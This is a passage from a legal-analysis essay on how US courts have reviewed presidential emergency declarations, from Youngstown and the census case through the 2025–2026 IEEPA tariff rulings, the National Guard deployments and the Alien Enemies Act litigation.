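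Roberts, writing for a six-justice majority, stressed that the Court did not defer to the government on what the First Amendment means. But he gave great weight to Congress's factual finding that any contribution to such groups helps their violence, and to a State Department official's sworn statement supporting it. He thought it unrealistic to demand hard proof of a connection when the aim was to prevent future harm. Justice Breyer, in dissent, objected that the government had produced no evidence that teaching people to petition the United Nations would help anyone commit violence.

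Of the three cases, *Humanitarian Law Project* is the most useful to a government defending a prediction of danger. In the other two, the Court relied heavily on how much discretion Congress had left to the executive. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the justices applied a demanding constitutional test and still accepted a forecast supported by little specific evidence. But Congress and the executive had agreed on that forecast, which they often have not done in a disputed emergency.

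### The steel mills and the census

In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike was about to close the steel industry. President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's mills, saying that a stoppage would endanger national defence. Less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Black's opinion for the Court found no statute that authorised the seizure and noted that Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. It also held that the president's power as commander in chief did not authorise the seizure.

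In *Youngstown*, Black did not dispute that a strike would be dangerous. The dissenters described the military situation at length because they thought it justified the seizure. The case is therefore a strong precedent against the argument that an emergency creates powers Congress has withheld, but it doesn't help much when Congress has granted a power and the plaintiff says the emergency is false.

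Justice Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than Black's. He argued that presidential power is at its lowest when the president acts against the will of Congress. Riegelhaupt, in *Manufactured Emergencies*, quotes his warning that the framers of the Constitution suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". She applies his framework to the border wall, which Congress had repeatedly refused to fund. She concludes that the courts should have ruled the emergency declaration unconstitutional, though she did not expect the Supreme Court to do so.

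In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for an agency willing to request it. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by four other justices on this point, wrote that courts need not "exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free", quoting an earlier judge. He called the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back to the Commerce Department.

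In the same opinion, the Court held that asking about citizenship was a reasonable choice on the evidence Ross had. He lost only because he had hidden his reason. Plaintiffs in an emergency case would need similarly good evidence of motive. They would also usually need an agency to sue, because the APA doesn't cover presidents.

Glass doubts that the census case will help much against emergency declarations. The Court described its ruling there as a narrow exception to the rule that judges don't inquire into executive motives, and it relied on census statutes that gave judges a standard to apply. In several briefs in *Biden v. Nebraska*, outside parties urged the justices to treat the COVID-19 emergency as a pretext for cancelling student debt. Justice Kavanaugh raised one professor's criticism at oral argument, but none of the opinions mentioned pretext.

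### Sanctions and the border wall

Lower courts have handled most challenges to economic emergencies, and they developed their approach before IEEPA existed. In 1971 President Nixon declared an emergency over the balance of payments and put a surcharge on imports. A federal appeals court upheld the surcharge in *United States v. Yoshida International* (1975) and said that declaring and continuing an emergency raised "essentially political questions". Another appeals court quoted those words in *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982), a case about illegal exports of laser mirrors to the Soviet Union, but added that it could still review whether the government had stayed within the power Congress delegated. Both cases arose under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, from which Congress took much of IEEPA's wording.

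Courts were equally reluctant in IEEPA cases. When President Reagan banned trade with Nicaragua in 1985, a trial court in Massachusetts treated whether Nicaragua really threatened the United States as a political question. On appeal, in *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987), the challengers argued that the emergency had lapsed because Congress had skipped the six-monthly meetings that the NEA requires. The appeals court disagreed, holding that Congress had to act to end an emergency. This ruled out a promising argument, since by Glass's count Congress should have met more than ninety times under that clause, and before 2019 only one member had even introduced a resolution to end an emergency. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), another appeals court refused to read the president's emergency powers narrowly and upheld a chemical engineer's conviction for dealings with Iran.

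Courts consistently deferred in these rulings, but the cases did not test that deference very hard. They concerned foreign policy, where presidents have powers of their own, and most emergencies of the period rested on events that few people disputed.

The border wall was a better test. President Trump had demanded $5.7 billion for it and let much of the government shut down for 35 days when Congress refused. On February 15, 2019, he signed a budget with $1.375 billion for the wall and declared an emergency, planning to use about $3.6 billion in military construction money. "I didn't need to do this," he told reporters. "But I'd rather do it much faster." As Riegelhaupt recounts, the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end the emergency, short of the two thirds needed to override his veto.

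Even with that evidence, the most successful challengers contested the spending rather than the emergency finding. The Sierra Club's suit concerned two laws. One let the Pentagon move money between accounts for "unforeseen military requirements" if Congress had not already refused to fund the item. That law did not depend on an emergency. The other allowed emergency military construction, but only for projects needed to support the armed forces. In 2020, the federal appeals court in California ruled for the Sierra Club under both laws without having to decide whether there was a crisis at the border.

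A Washington court refused to say whether an emergency existed in *Center for Biological Diversity*. A plaintiff in that case cited the census decision to argue that the court did not have to decide whether the border was in crisis, only whether the president had claimed a crisis to get around Congress. The judge found no workable standard for deciding this either, and held that the census case's exception for false reasons did not extend beyond the APA.

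The Supreme Court never decided whether the spending was lawful. President Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office, calling it unwarranted, but by then the Pentagon had spent billions of dollars and signed contracts that outlasted the declaration.

### Should judges define "national emergency"?

Glass concludes from such cases that courts will compare the government's means with its ends but will not ask whether an emergency exists. He finds the same pattern in the pandemic. The Supreme Court blocked a national ban on evictions in 2021 and a vaccination-or-testing rule for large employers in 2022 because the agencies lacked clear authority from Congress. It also stopped New York and California from limiting religious gatherings because it thought their rules treated worship worse than some other activities. The justices didn't deny that there was a pandemic, but they had been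 more deferential in its first months. Glass cites the law professor Amanda Tyler's suggestion that some of them may have stopped believing the emergency was real, which would mean they were asking whether it still existed, as Holmes had in *Chastleton*, without saying so.

Glass thinks reviewing the measures taken in an emergency is not enough, because many emergency statutes plainly authorise drastic measures and courts tend to intervene after much of the damage is done. He therefore wants judges to interpret "national emergency" as they interpret other vague terms. Antitrust law, for example, bans every contract "in restraint of trade", and courts have spent more than a century working out what that means.

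He would start with the dictionary meaning of an emergency as something sudden, grave and urgent, much as the Congressional Research Service did. On that definition, he argues, climate change, access to abortion and student debt do not qualify, however serious they are. The NEA's history also supports a narrow reading, since Congress dropped the broad House wording and a Senate committee said the Act was not meant to enlarge executive power. Judges would also check the facts the president asserted. They would need only enough of a definition to recognise a situation that clearly falls outside it.

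He would reserve this closer review for "partisan emergencies", which are disputed declarations about domestic matters. A court could treat a bill in Congress to end the emergency as a sign of dispute, and could treat a matter as domestic if Congress normally handles it, as it does student loans or infrastructure. The first test seems too easy to meet, because any member of the opposition can introduce a bill, and someone always would if it led to stricter review.

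The argument for deference begins with the National Emergencies Act (NEA), which does not define "national emergency." The law professor Mark Nevitt, quoted by Glass, reads that omission as delegating the decision to the president. Against this, Glass relies on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. But under the same ruling, courts must respect a choice that Congress has validly delegated, and the two sides disagree about whether the NEA delegates this one.

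The practical reasons for deference have changed little since Story's time, apart from the greater emphasis on expertise after *Egan*:

- **Expertise:** Officials who follow a threat every day can predict it better than a judge who sees it once.
- **Secrecy:** The best evidence may be classified, and disclosing it may help an enemy.
- **Speed:** A government that has to prove its case before acting may act too late.
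- **Accountability:** Voters can remove a president who invents an emergency, but they can't remove a federal judge.

The strength of these reasons depends on the facts in dispute. Expertise matters much more when the government is predicting what a hostile group will do than when the question is whether a problem that has existed for twenty years is sudden. Secrecy was no obstacle in the Texas oil fields, where witnesses could describe what they had seen. The need for speed is a good reason to let an order take effect at once but a poor one for leaving it unexamined months later. Story's confidence in elections also assumed a president who might run again, which a second-term president now cannot do.

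Glass acknowledges other risks. Judges might divide along party lines, and plaintiffs would file where they expected a friendly judge. A president who believed the danger was grave might ignore a ruling. Before the Supreme Court upheld the military trial of German saboteurs in 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt let it be known that he would have them shot if they were found guilty, whatever the justices decided.

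Those risks are a reason to use a modest test, and Holmes provided one in 1924. A court could accept any finding that a reasonable official might have made and reject only an obvious mistake. Judges would not have to sort emergencies into partisan and ordinary ones. They would probably reject few declarations, because most presidents can point to some real problem, but the test would have been enough to reject Governor Sterling's claim of an insurrection.

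## What did the tariff cases decide about emergencies under IEEPA?

All four courts that ruled on President Trump's IEEPA tariffs ruled against him, but none decided whether the two emergencies he had declared to justify them were real. The cases gave the courts a good opportunity to review those findings, because the plaintiffs had clearly been injured and disputed the emergencies as well as the tariffs. Both declarations remained in effect after the tariffs ended.

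### The emergencies, the tariffs and the suits

The president declared the drug emergency on February 1, 2025, and put a 10% duty on most Chinese goods alongside the 25% on most Canadian and Mexican ones. On April 2 he declared another emergency over "large and persistent" trade deficits, which he said had hollowed out American manufacturing and undermined critical supply chains. This time he put a duty of at least 10% on goods from almost every country, with higher rates for dozens of them. The Supreme Court later recounted that the trade-deficit duty on Chinese goods rose from 34% to 84% and then, a day later, to 125%. With the drug tariffs added, the total duty on most Chinese goods was 145%.

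Two small businesses, including the toy company Learning Resources, sued in the federal district court in Washington. Five others, led by the wine importer V.O.S. Selections, sued in the Court of International Trade, a specialist federal court in New York, and twelve states brought their own case there. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*, the five businesses argued that IEEPA did not authorise the tariffs and that long-standing trade deficits could not be an "unusual and extraordinary threat".

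### The trade court and the words "deal with"

On May 28, 2025, a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of International Trade unanimously struck down both sets of tariffs in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*, each for a different reason.

The judges rejected the worldwide tariffs because of the measure the president chose, without ruling on whether the trade deficits were an emergency. They held that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA did not include a power to set unlimited duties. They also pointed to section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which Congress wrote for balance-of-payments problems and which limits a surcharge to 15% and 150 days. Those limits would mean little if a president could respond to a trade deficit with unlimited duties under IEEPA. The judges did not decide whether IEEPA could ever support a tariff, as the U.S. Court of International Trade confirmed in a later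 opinion.

For the drug tariffs, the judges relied on the condition that a president may use IEEPA only "to deal with" an unusual and extraordinary threat. The government said that whether the tariffs met this condition was a political question. The judges disagreed because courts can interpret the conditions Congress sets.

The judges read "deal with" as requiring a direct link between the measure and the problem. A dam deals with flooding by holding back a river, and a tax deals with a budget deficit by raising revenue. But a duty on lawful goods does nothing directly to stop a smuggler. The government replied that the tariffs put pressure on Canada, Mexico and China to act against traffickers. The judges objected that a president could defend almost any use of IEEPA as leverage, so the requirement would exclude hardly anything. They did not question whether the pressure was wise or would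 work.

The judges accepted the president's description of the drug crisis and took no evidence about smuggling. They interpreted a statutory condition and applied it to the government's own account of how the tariffs were supposed to work, so they did not quite review the emergency finding itself. But the ruling came closer to doing so than the border-wall cases had, because it treated the declared threat as a limit on what the president could do in response.

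The "direct link" test has two weaknesses. The president's orders had described the threat partly as the three governments' failure to intercept traffickers, and pressure on a government is a fairly direct response to its failure to act. The test is also hard to reconcile with ordinary sanctions, which usually work through pressure. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), a case about the Iran hostage crisis, the Supreme Court accepted that a president could use frozen Iranian assets as a "bargaining chip". Those assets belonged to the country holding the hostages, whereas American importers pay tariffs, but President Reagan's ban on trade with Nicaragua also hurt American traders. A looser test, requiring a plausible explanation of how the pressure would reduce the threat, would leave most sanctions intact, and the drug tariffs would probably have passed it.

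### The appeal and the dismissed case

The Federal Circuit (2025), which hears appeals from the trade court, ruled against the tariffs on August 29 by seven votes to four. The majority held that IEEPA did not authorise either set of tariffs because they were "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". It did not rely on the words "deal with". Four of the seven judges would also have held that the Act authorises no tariffs at all. Judge Taranto, writing for the four dissenters, thought the Act allowed the tariffs, so he also had to consider the threat requirement. He concluded that the president had met it.

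Meanwhile, the district court in Washington had ruled for Learning Resources, also holding that IEEPA authorises no tariffs. The lower courts put both rulings on hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), so importers kept paying the tariffs until the Supreme Court decided the two cases together on February 20, 2026.

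The justices ordered the dismissal of *Learning Resources*, the case that gave the decision its name, because the company had sued in the wrong court. Only the trade court can hear a suit against the government that arises out of a law "providing for" tariffs. The district judge had reasoned that IEEPA is not such a law because it doesn't authorise tariffs, but this meant deciding the main issue just to determine where the case belonged. The Supreme Court settled the question of where to sue without relying on that issue. The president's orders had amended the official tariff schedule, and by statute such amendments count as law for all purposes, so the suits arose out of a tariff law whether or not IEEPA allowed the tariffs. The three dissenters agreed on this point.

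The *V.O.S. Selections* plaintiffs had sued in the right court, so the justices could decide the merits in their case. The rule on where to sue is specific to tariffs, so a company challenging an IEEPA order that freezes its property would still normally go to a district court.

### "Regulate ... importation"

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for himself and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, a tariff is a tax, and the government conceded that the president has no peacetime power of his own to impose one. The tariffs were therefore lawful only if Congress had granted that power in IEEPA.

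Roberts found no such grant in IEEPA. The relevant clause lists nine things a president may do to foreign property dealings, such as "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", and none of them is to tax. The government relied on "regulate", but it could not name one of the many federal laws letting agencies regulate something in which that word included a power to tax. It admitted, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission can regulate share trading but cannot tax it. The clause also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional. No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the Act's nearly fifty years.

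The government's best historical argument was *Yoshida*, which upheld President Nixon's import surcharge based on words in IEEPA's predecessor. Congress used the same words in IEEPA two years later. Roberts replied that one limited decision by a specialist court had not given the words a settled meaning.

Justice Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, added a textual argument. IEEPA's nine verbs apply to eleven kinds of dealing, which makes 99 possible actions, and a tariff would be the only one that raises revenue. Jackson also wrote separately, relying on the committee reports from 1941 and 1977, which describe a power to control or freeze foreign property.

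The justices answered only whether the law permits the measure, which is one of four questions a court can face in an emergency case. They did not interpret "unusual and extraordinary threat" or "deal with", examine any facts about drugs or trade, or consider whether anyone had been denied a fair procedure.

### Major questions in an emergency

Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to show clear authorisation from Congress when it claims a power of great economic and political importance. The Court had already used the doctrine against the cancellation of student debt. Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Barrett, applied it to the tariffs, which the government itself had forecast would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion.

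The government asked for emergency statutes to be exempt from the rule that Congress must clearly authorize major delegations of its power, arguing that Congress writes these statutes broadly because nobody can foresee every crisis. Roberts refused because the Court had rejected nearly the same argument in the student-debt case, and because he thought emergencies gave presidents an easy pretext for taking over Congress's powers. He reasoned that a Congress worried about this would speak clearly before giving those powers away.

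Roberts also treated the government's position on judicial review as a reason to doubt its reading of the statute. On the government's view, he wrote, a president could gain an unlimited tariff power just by declaring an emergency, no court could review the declaration, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could end it. He thought it unlikely that Congress had granted so much power in vague language. A government lawyer who claims that a finding is unreviewable therefore risks leading judges to read the powers that follow from it more narrowly.

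The reach of this part of the opinion is uncertain. Kagan's group thought the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the statute led to the same result. Justice Kavanaugh, who supports the doctrine in domestic cases, would not apply it to foreign affairs, and he counted six justices who would not. But he, Thomas and Alito joined the student-debt ruling, so the doctrine probably still has six votes in a domestic emergency. An emergency order aimed at an American industry would be more vulnerable to the doctrine than one aimed at a foreign government.

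Even supporters of the major questions doctrine disagree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress, which he says can find it nearly impossible to take back a power once a president has it. He accepts that the doctrine may apply less strongly where the president has his own constitutional powers, such as command of the armed forces. Barrett sees it as a common-sense way of reading a statute in context and doubts that judges may demand extra clarity from Congress. She would more often accept general words in an emergency law as enough to authorize a president's action.

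### The dissents

Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, thought the tariffs plainly lawful. He wrote that tariffs have always been a normal way to regulate imports, and that anyone following the news in 1977 would have known that Nixon had used the same words to justify his surcharge. He also pointed to *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), in which the Supreme Court unanimously let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a law that referred only to "adjusting" imports. And he found the majority's result strange because it let a president block every import from China under IEEPA but not charge a $1 duty on any of them.

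That last argument makes sense as policy, since a tariff is often milder than a ban. Roberts answered that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises money, and the Constitution's drafters took particular care to keep that power with Congress. He also distinguished *Algonquin*, because the oil statute let the president take whatever action "he deems necessary" and mentioned duties in a neighbouring clause.

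Justice Thomas wrote separately that the Constitution allows Congress to delegate its power over import duties to the president, because importing is a privilege and not a right. He said in passing that the president had satisfied IEEPA's conditions, but did not discuss the evidence for either emergency.

### Refunds and replacement tariffs

The majority did not mention refunds, although Kavanaugh warned that paying them was likely to be a "mess". In March 2026, the customs agency told the trade court that about 330,000 importers had paid roughly $166 billion in IEEPA duties. That same month, a trade court judge ordered refunds for importers generally, including those that had not sued.

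On the day of the Supreme Court's ruling, the president replaced part of the lost tariffs with a 10% surcharge under section 122, the law with the 150-day limit. The surcharge was due to expire in July unless Congress extended it. The U.S. Court of International Trade ruled against the surcharge too in *The State of Oregon v. United States* (2026), but its injunction protected only the state of Washington and two companies, Burlap and Barrel and Basic Fun. The court dismissed the claims of Oregon and several other states.

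Section 122 requires "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits, and the majority held that the trade deficits the president had cited were not the kind Congress meant. The judges interpreted a statutory trigger and compared it with the president's stated reasons, which no court had done with the "unusual and extraordinary threat" in IEEPA. Their task was easier because economists measure the balance of payments.

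### Could a court have rejected the emergencies?

Only Justice Kavanaugh addressed the plaintiffs' argument that there was no unusual and extraordinary threat. He called it "insubstantial" in a footnote and cited Judge Taranto's dissent. The majority's silence doesn't mean it agreed with him or with the government's claim that declarations are unreviewable.

Both declarations therefore remained available to support other measures. Kagan gave import quotas as an example of what IEEPA allows, and Kavanaugh noted that nobody disputed the president's power to impose quotas or embargoes, but Roberts declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports. A president who can no longer use the trade deficit to justify taxing Chinese toys might still try to use it to justify banning them.

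Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University who helped bring the *V.O.S. Selections* case, argues that courts should decide without deference whether an emergency exists. If the president's word is enough to establish one, he can use powers Congress granted for emergencies whenever he likes. Somin would make the government prove the facts its power depends on. He thinks the trade deficit fails any serious test, because the United States has run one for decades and most economists don't consider it dangerous in itself.

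The government told the justices that growing deficits had brought the country to the brink of an economic and security catastrophe, and that judging such a danger was the president's job. According to the April 2025 order, the annual deficit in goods had grown by more than 40% in five years and reached $1.2 trillion in 2024. A long-standing problem can become unusually severe, and IEEPA does not require a threat to be sudden.

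Kavanaugh supported the familiar argument that Congress is the proper check on a president by arguing that it can restrain one without a two-thirds majority, because either house can refuse to fund a policy. Congress has used that power before, for instance to stop transfers of prisoners from Guantánamo to the United States. But it works less well against a tariff, which brings in far more than it costs to collect, and a house that tried it might have to hold up the budget for the whole customs service.

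Kavanaugh's opinion also contains an argument for judicial review. He wrote that IEEPA is "not a blank check", and the first limit he listed was that the measure must deal with an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. He relied on the same limit to show that Congress had not given away too much of its power. If no court can enforce that limit, it restrains the president much less than his argument assumes.

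Somin is right that a condition should have some effect, but full review without deference would require judges to answer two different kinds of question. The first is whether a deficit that has existed every year since 1976 can be "unusual". This is mostly a question about what the word means, and it needs little evidence because the president himself called the deficits "persistent" in his order. The second is whether those deficits would leave the country unable to produce enough weapons in a war. This is a forecast, and judges have good reason to defer on it. The forecast would probably survive the modest test that Justice Holmes used in 1924, under which a court rejects only an obvious mistake, but the government would have more trouble showing that the deficits are "unusual".

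The drug emergency as a whole would have been harder to attack, because overdoses were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. The case was weakest for Canada. In the 2024 fiscal year, American officers seized about 43 pounds of fentanyl at the Canadian border, compared with more than 21,000 pounds at the Mexican border. Seizures are an imperfect measure of smuggling, and even 43 pounds is enough to kill a great many people. But a court that reviewed the facts would at least have asked why the president had found an extraordinary threat at both borders and imposed the same 25% duty on both countries.

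## How have courts treated findings of invasion, rebellion and energy shortage since 2025?

In the tariff cases, judges could rule on the tariffs without ruling on the emergency. That is harder when the government takes over a state's National Guard, deports people as enemy aliens or orders a coal plant to stay open. The laws behind those measures plainly allow them once a stated condition exists, so the lawsuits have mostly been about whether that condition was met.

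Judges have generally decided for themselves what words such as "invasion" and "rebellion" mean, and have been slower to question the government's facts. A ruling about a Michigan coal plant complicates the view, which many lawyers would hold, that concrete words like "invasion" restrain a president more than "emergency" does.

### Los Angeles and the "colorable" test

State governors normally command the National Guard. Under section 12406 of the federal military code, the president can take control of it if there is an invasion by a foreign nation or the danger of one, if there is a rebellion against the federal government or the danger of one, or if he "is unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States".

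On June 7, 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Trump used this law to take control of at least 2,000 members of the California Guard. His memorandum described protests that obstructed the law as "a form of rebellion". Governor Gavin Newsom sued, and on June 12 Judge Charles Breyer ruled against the president. Breyer held that a rebellion must be armed, organised, open and directed against the government as a whole. He also found that the president was not "unable" to execute the laws, because immigration officers were still making arrests.

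A week later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put Breyer's ruling on hold in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). The government had argued, citing *Martin v. Mott*, that no court could review the president's decision. The three judges rejected this argument because it would let a president call out the Guard on no evidence. But they chose a very lenient test, taken partly from *Sterling v. Constantin*. A court asks only whether the president made a "colorable assessment" (roughly, one that is plausible on its face) of the situation and of what the statute requires, within a "range of honest judgment".

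A US appeals court allowed President Trump to keep the National Guard deployed in California. The judges thought he could be "unable" to execute the laws without being completely prevented from doing so, but they did not think just any minor interference was enough. According to JURIST's *US appeals court allows Trump to keep National Guard deployed in California* (2025), the evidence they accepted included protesters throwing objects at immigration vehicles and breaching the parking garage of a federal building. They did not decide whether there had been a rebellion.

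Ilya Somin objected in Reason (2025) that such a loose reading of "unable" makes the rest of the law pointless, since any invasion or rebellion stops the president from executing some laws. He is right that the three conditions should be read together, and the other two, invasion and rebellion, are much graver than a breached garage. But his argument doesn't establish how much obstruction is enough, and the judges deferred to the president on that question.

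### Which facts count in Portland?

In late September 2025 the president took federal control of 200 members of the Oregon National Guard to protect an immigration building in Portland. Judge Karin Immergut, whom he had appointed, applied the Ninth Circuit's lenient test and still blocked the deployment. Violent protests in June had forced the building to close for several weeks, but the protests were mostly small and quiet in the period before the president's order.

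In *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), two of three Ninth Circuit judges disagreed with Immergut. Above the Law reported that they faulted her for imposing "undefined temporal restrictions" on the facts the president could consider. In their view, the president could therefore count the violence of early summer. The site's commentator replied that the statute is in the present tense, so the president has to be unable to enforce the law when he acts. That seems the better reading, although the violence in June is some evidence of what might happen again.

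The third judge, Susan Graber, dissented sharply. Soon after, the government admitted that it had overstated how many federal protective officers it had sent to Portland, a figure the majority had relied on. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and vacated the panel's ruling.

Immergut meanwhile held a three-day trial. In November she permanently barred the deployment, finding that the president had no lawful basis for it even with great deference to him. No other judge in these disputes tested a presidential finding so thoroughly, with live witnesses and cross-examination. The facts suited a trial because local police and federal officers had been at the building every night and could describe what they saw.

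### The Supreme Court on "regular forces"

The president also took control of about 300 Illinois Guard members in October 2025 and sent troops from Texas, citing protests at an immigration facility in Broadview, outside Chicago. A trial judge found federal officials' accounts of the protests unreliable. The appeals court in Chicago agreed that the facts did not justify the takeover, again after giving the president considerable deference.

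On December 23, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to let the deployment go ahead, without weighing what had happened at Broadview. The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military, not immigration officers or police. On that reading, the president must be unable to enforce the law even with the army. That condition can be met only where the army may lawfully enforce the law, which the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 usually forbids. The government had not identified any law that allowed it in Illinois.

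Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result on narrower grounds. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented and objected that the majority had relied on an argument Illinois had not made, which came from a law professor's brief. Justice Gorsuch also dissented.

The interim ruling depended on two words that had received little attention in June. It may also push a determined president towards the Insurrection Act. Kavanaugh warned that the majority's reading could lead presidents to use the regular military instead of the Guard, which that Act permits. One of its provisions applies "whenever the President considers" that unlawful obstruction has made ordinary enforcement impracticable, wording that leaves judges much less to enforce.

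After the ruling, Chief Judge Murguia of the Ninth Circuit told the parties in *State of Oregon v. Trump* to confer about what should happen to the Portland appeals. In January the government asked to drop them, and Murguia (2026) dismissed them on February 17, so Immergut's injunction stands.

### California again

By December 2025 the federal government had controlled part of the California National Guard for six months. It argued that once the initial takeover was valid, courts could not review any extension. Judge Breyer ordered it to return the troops to state control. His *Order Granting Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (N.D. Cal. 2025) said of the government that "the only check they want is a blank one". The deployment ended after the Supreme Court's Illinois ruling.

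The Ninth Circuit decided the original appeal on October 23, 2026, after refusing to let the government drop it, according to Moore (2026) in *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*. The judges voted two to one, with a Trump appointee in the majority, to uphold the injunction against the 2025 deployment. The same three judges had left the claim of rebellion open in June 2025, but they now found that it failed even the lenient test and was not "a colorable assessment", as quoted in the California governor's press release, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026).

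Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, points out that the decision has little immediate effect because the troops had left months before. He values it for confirming that courts can review such findings and for defining "rebellion" narrowly. The definition probably mattered most to the outcome. If a rebellion must be close to an organised attempt to overthrow federal authority, a judge can accept nearly everything the government says about violent protests in Los Angeles and still find that they fell far short of one. The government has until January 2027 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

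### Can a gang carry out an invasion?

The Alien Enemies Act applies during a declared war, or when a "foreign nation or government" carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion" and the president publicly proclaims it. In March 2025 President Trump proclaimed that the gang Tren de Aragua was doing this at the direction of the Venezuelan government. An American intelligence assessment the next month concluded that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang's activities in the United States.

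In *Trump v. J.G.G.* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that detainees had to challenge their removal under the Alien Enemies Act through habeas corpus, the traditional procedure for contesting detention, in the district where they were held. The Court said that review under the Act is limited but covers the Act's meaning and constitutionality. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), it held that about 24 hours' notice, with no information on how to contest removal, was not enough. It kept a ban on removals from northern Texas in place while the lower courts considered the remaining issues.

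Since detainees had to sue where they were being held, several trial judges soon had to rule on the same proclamation. Two of them, both Trump appointees, reached opposite conclusions because they defined "predatory incursion" differently. Judge Fernando Rodriguez in southern Texas said he could not investigate whether the proclamation was true, so he asked whether the conduct it described would, if true, count as an invasion or a predatory incursion. He thought both terms required an organised armed force entering the country, and that drug trafficking and violent crime did not qualify. In Pennsylvania, Judge Stephanie Haines also did not review the president's factual claims, but she read "predatory incursion" to cover hostile entry by a cohesive group intent on seriously disrupting public safety. She upheld the proclamation because it met that definition.

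In September 2025, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, became the first appeals court to decide whether the president's findings described an invasion or a predatory incursion. In *W.M.M. v. Trump*, the continuation of *A.A.R.P.*, a panel ruled two to one that they did not. The majority thought that encouraging migrants to enter illegally was not the modern equivalent of sending an armed force.

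The full court vacated that ruling to rehear the case, then dismissed the case on August 13, 2026, without deciding whether the president had used the Act properly, according to ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026). The judges considered the dispute moot because the government had deported the three plaintiffs under other laws, according to Law360's *Full 5th Circ. Moots Challenge Of Trump's Use Of Enemies Act*. The *J.G.G.* case continued in Washington over the men whom the government had already sent to a prison in El Salvador. In December 2025, the trial judge found that the government had denied them due process, but again left the meaning of "invasion" unresolved.

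The word "invasion" also matters outside deportation cases. One Trump-appointed judge on the Fifth Circuit used the dismissal to describe how a presidential declaration of invasion could end birthright citizenship, according to Raw Story's *Trump judge quietly flags 'blank check' that could end birthright citizenship* (2026). In November the Supreme Court agreed to review a separate proclamation that declared an invasion at the border and blocked people arriving there from seeking asylum, as Law360's *Justices Will Review If Trump Can Bypass Asylum At Border* reported. The justices could avoid defining an invasion by deciding only whether the law permits the measure, as in the tariff case.

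### Judges who would not review these findings

Judge Ryan Nelson, one of the two judges in the Portland majority, wrote separately that Guard deployments under section 12406 "are not reviewable by federal courts", according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit upholds stay of TRO blocking Trump's federalization of California Guard*. He applied the lenient test because precedent required it, but he would not have reviewed the facts at all. Justice Story took essentially the same position in 1827 on an almost identical kind of power.

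Judge Andrew Oldham made the fullest modern case for deference in his dissent from the Fifth Circuit panel's decision in *W.M.M.* He argued that a presidential declaration under the Alien Enemies Act is conclusive, and that no court in more than two centuries had second-guessed one. In his view, the majority had treated the president like an ordinary plaintiff in a contract dispute, who has to plead enough facts to convince a judge. He thought courts were badly placed to review such declarations because the Constitution gives decisions about foreign threats to the elected branches.

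The historical argument is weaker than it sounds, because no president before 2025 had relied on an "invasion" and so courts had no occasion to second-guess one. Presidents had used the Act only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars, when Congress had declared war and the Act's condition was plainly met. Oldham's point about institutional competence is stronger. A judge cannot easily find out what a foreign government has ordered a gang to do, and even intelligence agencies may disagree. But the panel had decided little more than whether "invasion" includes drug dealing, which a judge can do without secret information.

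Some judges have favored less deference. The full Ninth Circuit declined in October 2025 to rehear the first Los Angeles ruling, over a dissent. In a later statement in the Portland case, published by the Ninth Circuit (2025), one judge urged colleagues to rethink the "colorable assessment" test. The judge relied on the history of the constitutional clause under which the federal government protects a state against domestic violence when the state asks, and reasoned that a president who sends troops into a state over its objection has a weak claim to extra deference. The full court never decided the question because the government dropped the appeals.

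### A coal plant and the word "emergency"

On his first day back in office, President Trump declared a national energy emergency, citing high prices and a "precariously inadequate and intermittent energy supply". As Kranz notes, the declaration directed agencies to speed up oil, gas, coal, nuclear and some other projects but left out wind, solar and storage. A challenger could use that omission as evidence of pretext, since those projects could also help relieve a shortage.

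No court has needed to decide the point in the power-plant cases, because the Department of Energy's orders depend on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, not on the president's declaration. Outside wartime, the department may use that section when it determines that "an emergency exists" because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, generating facilities or fuel, or "other causes".

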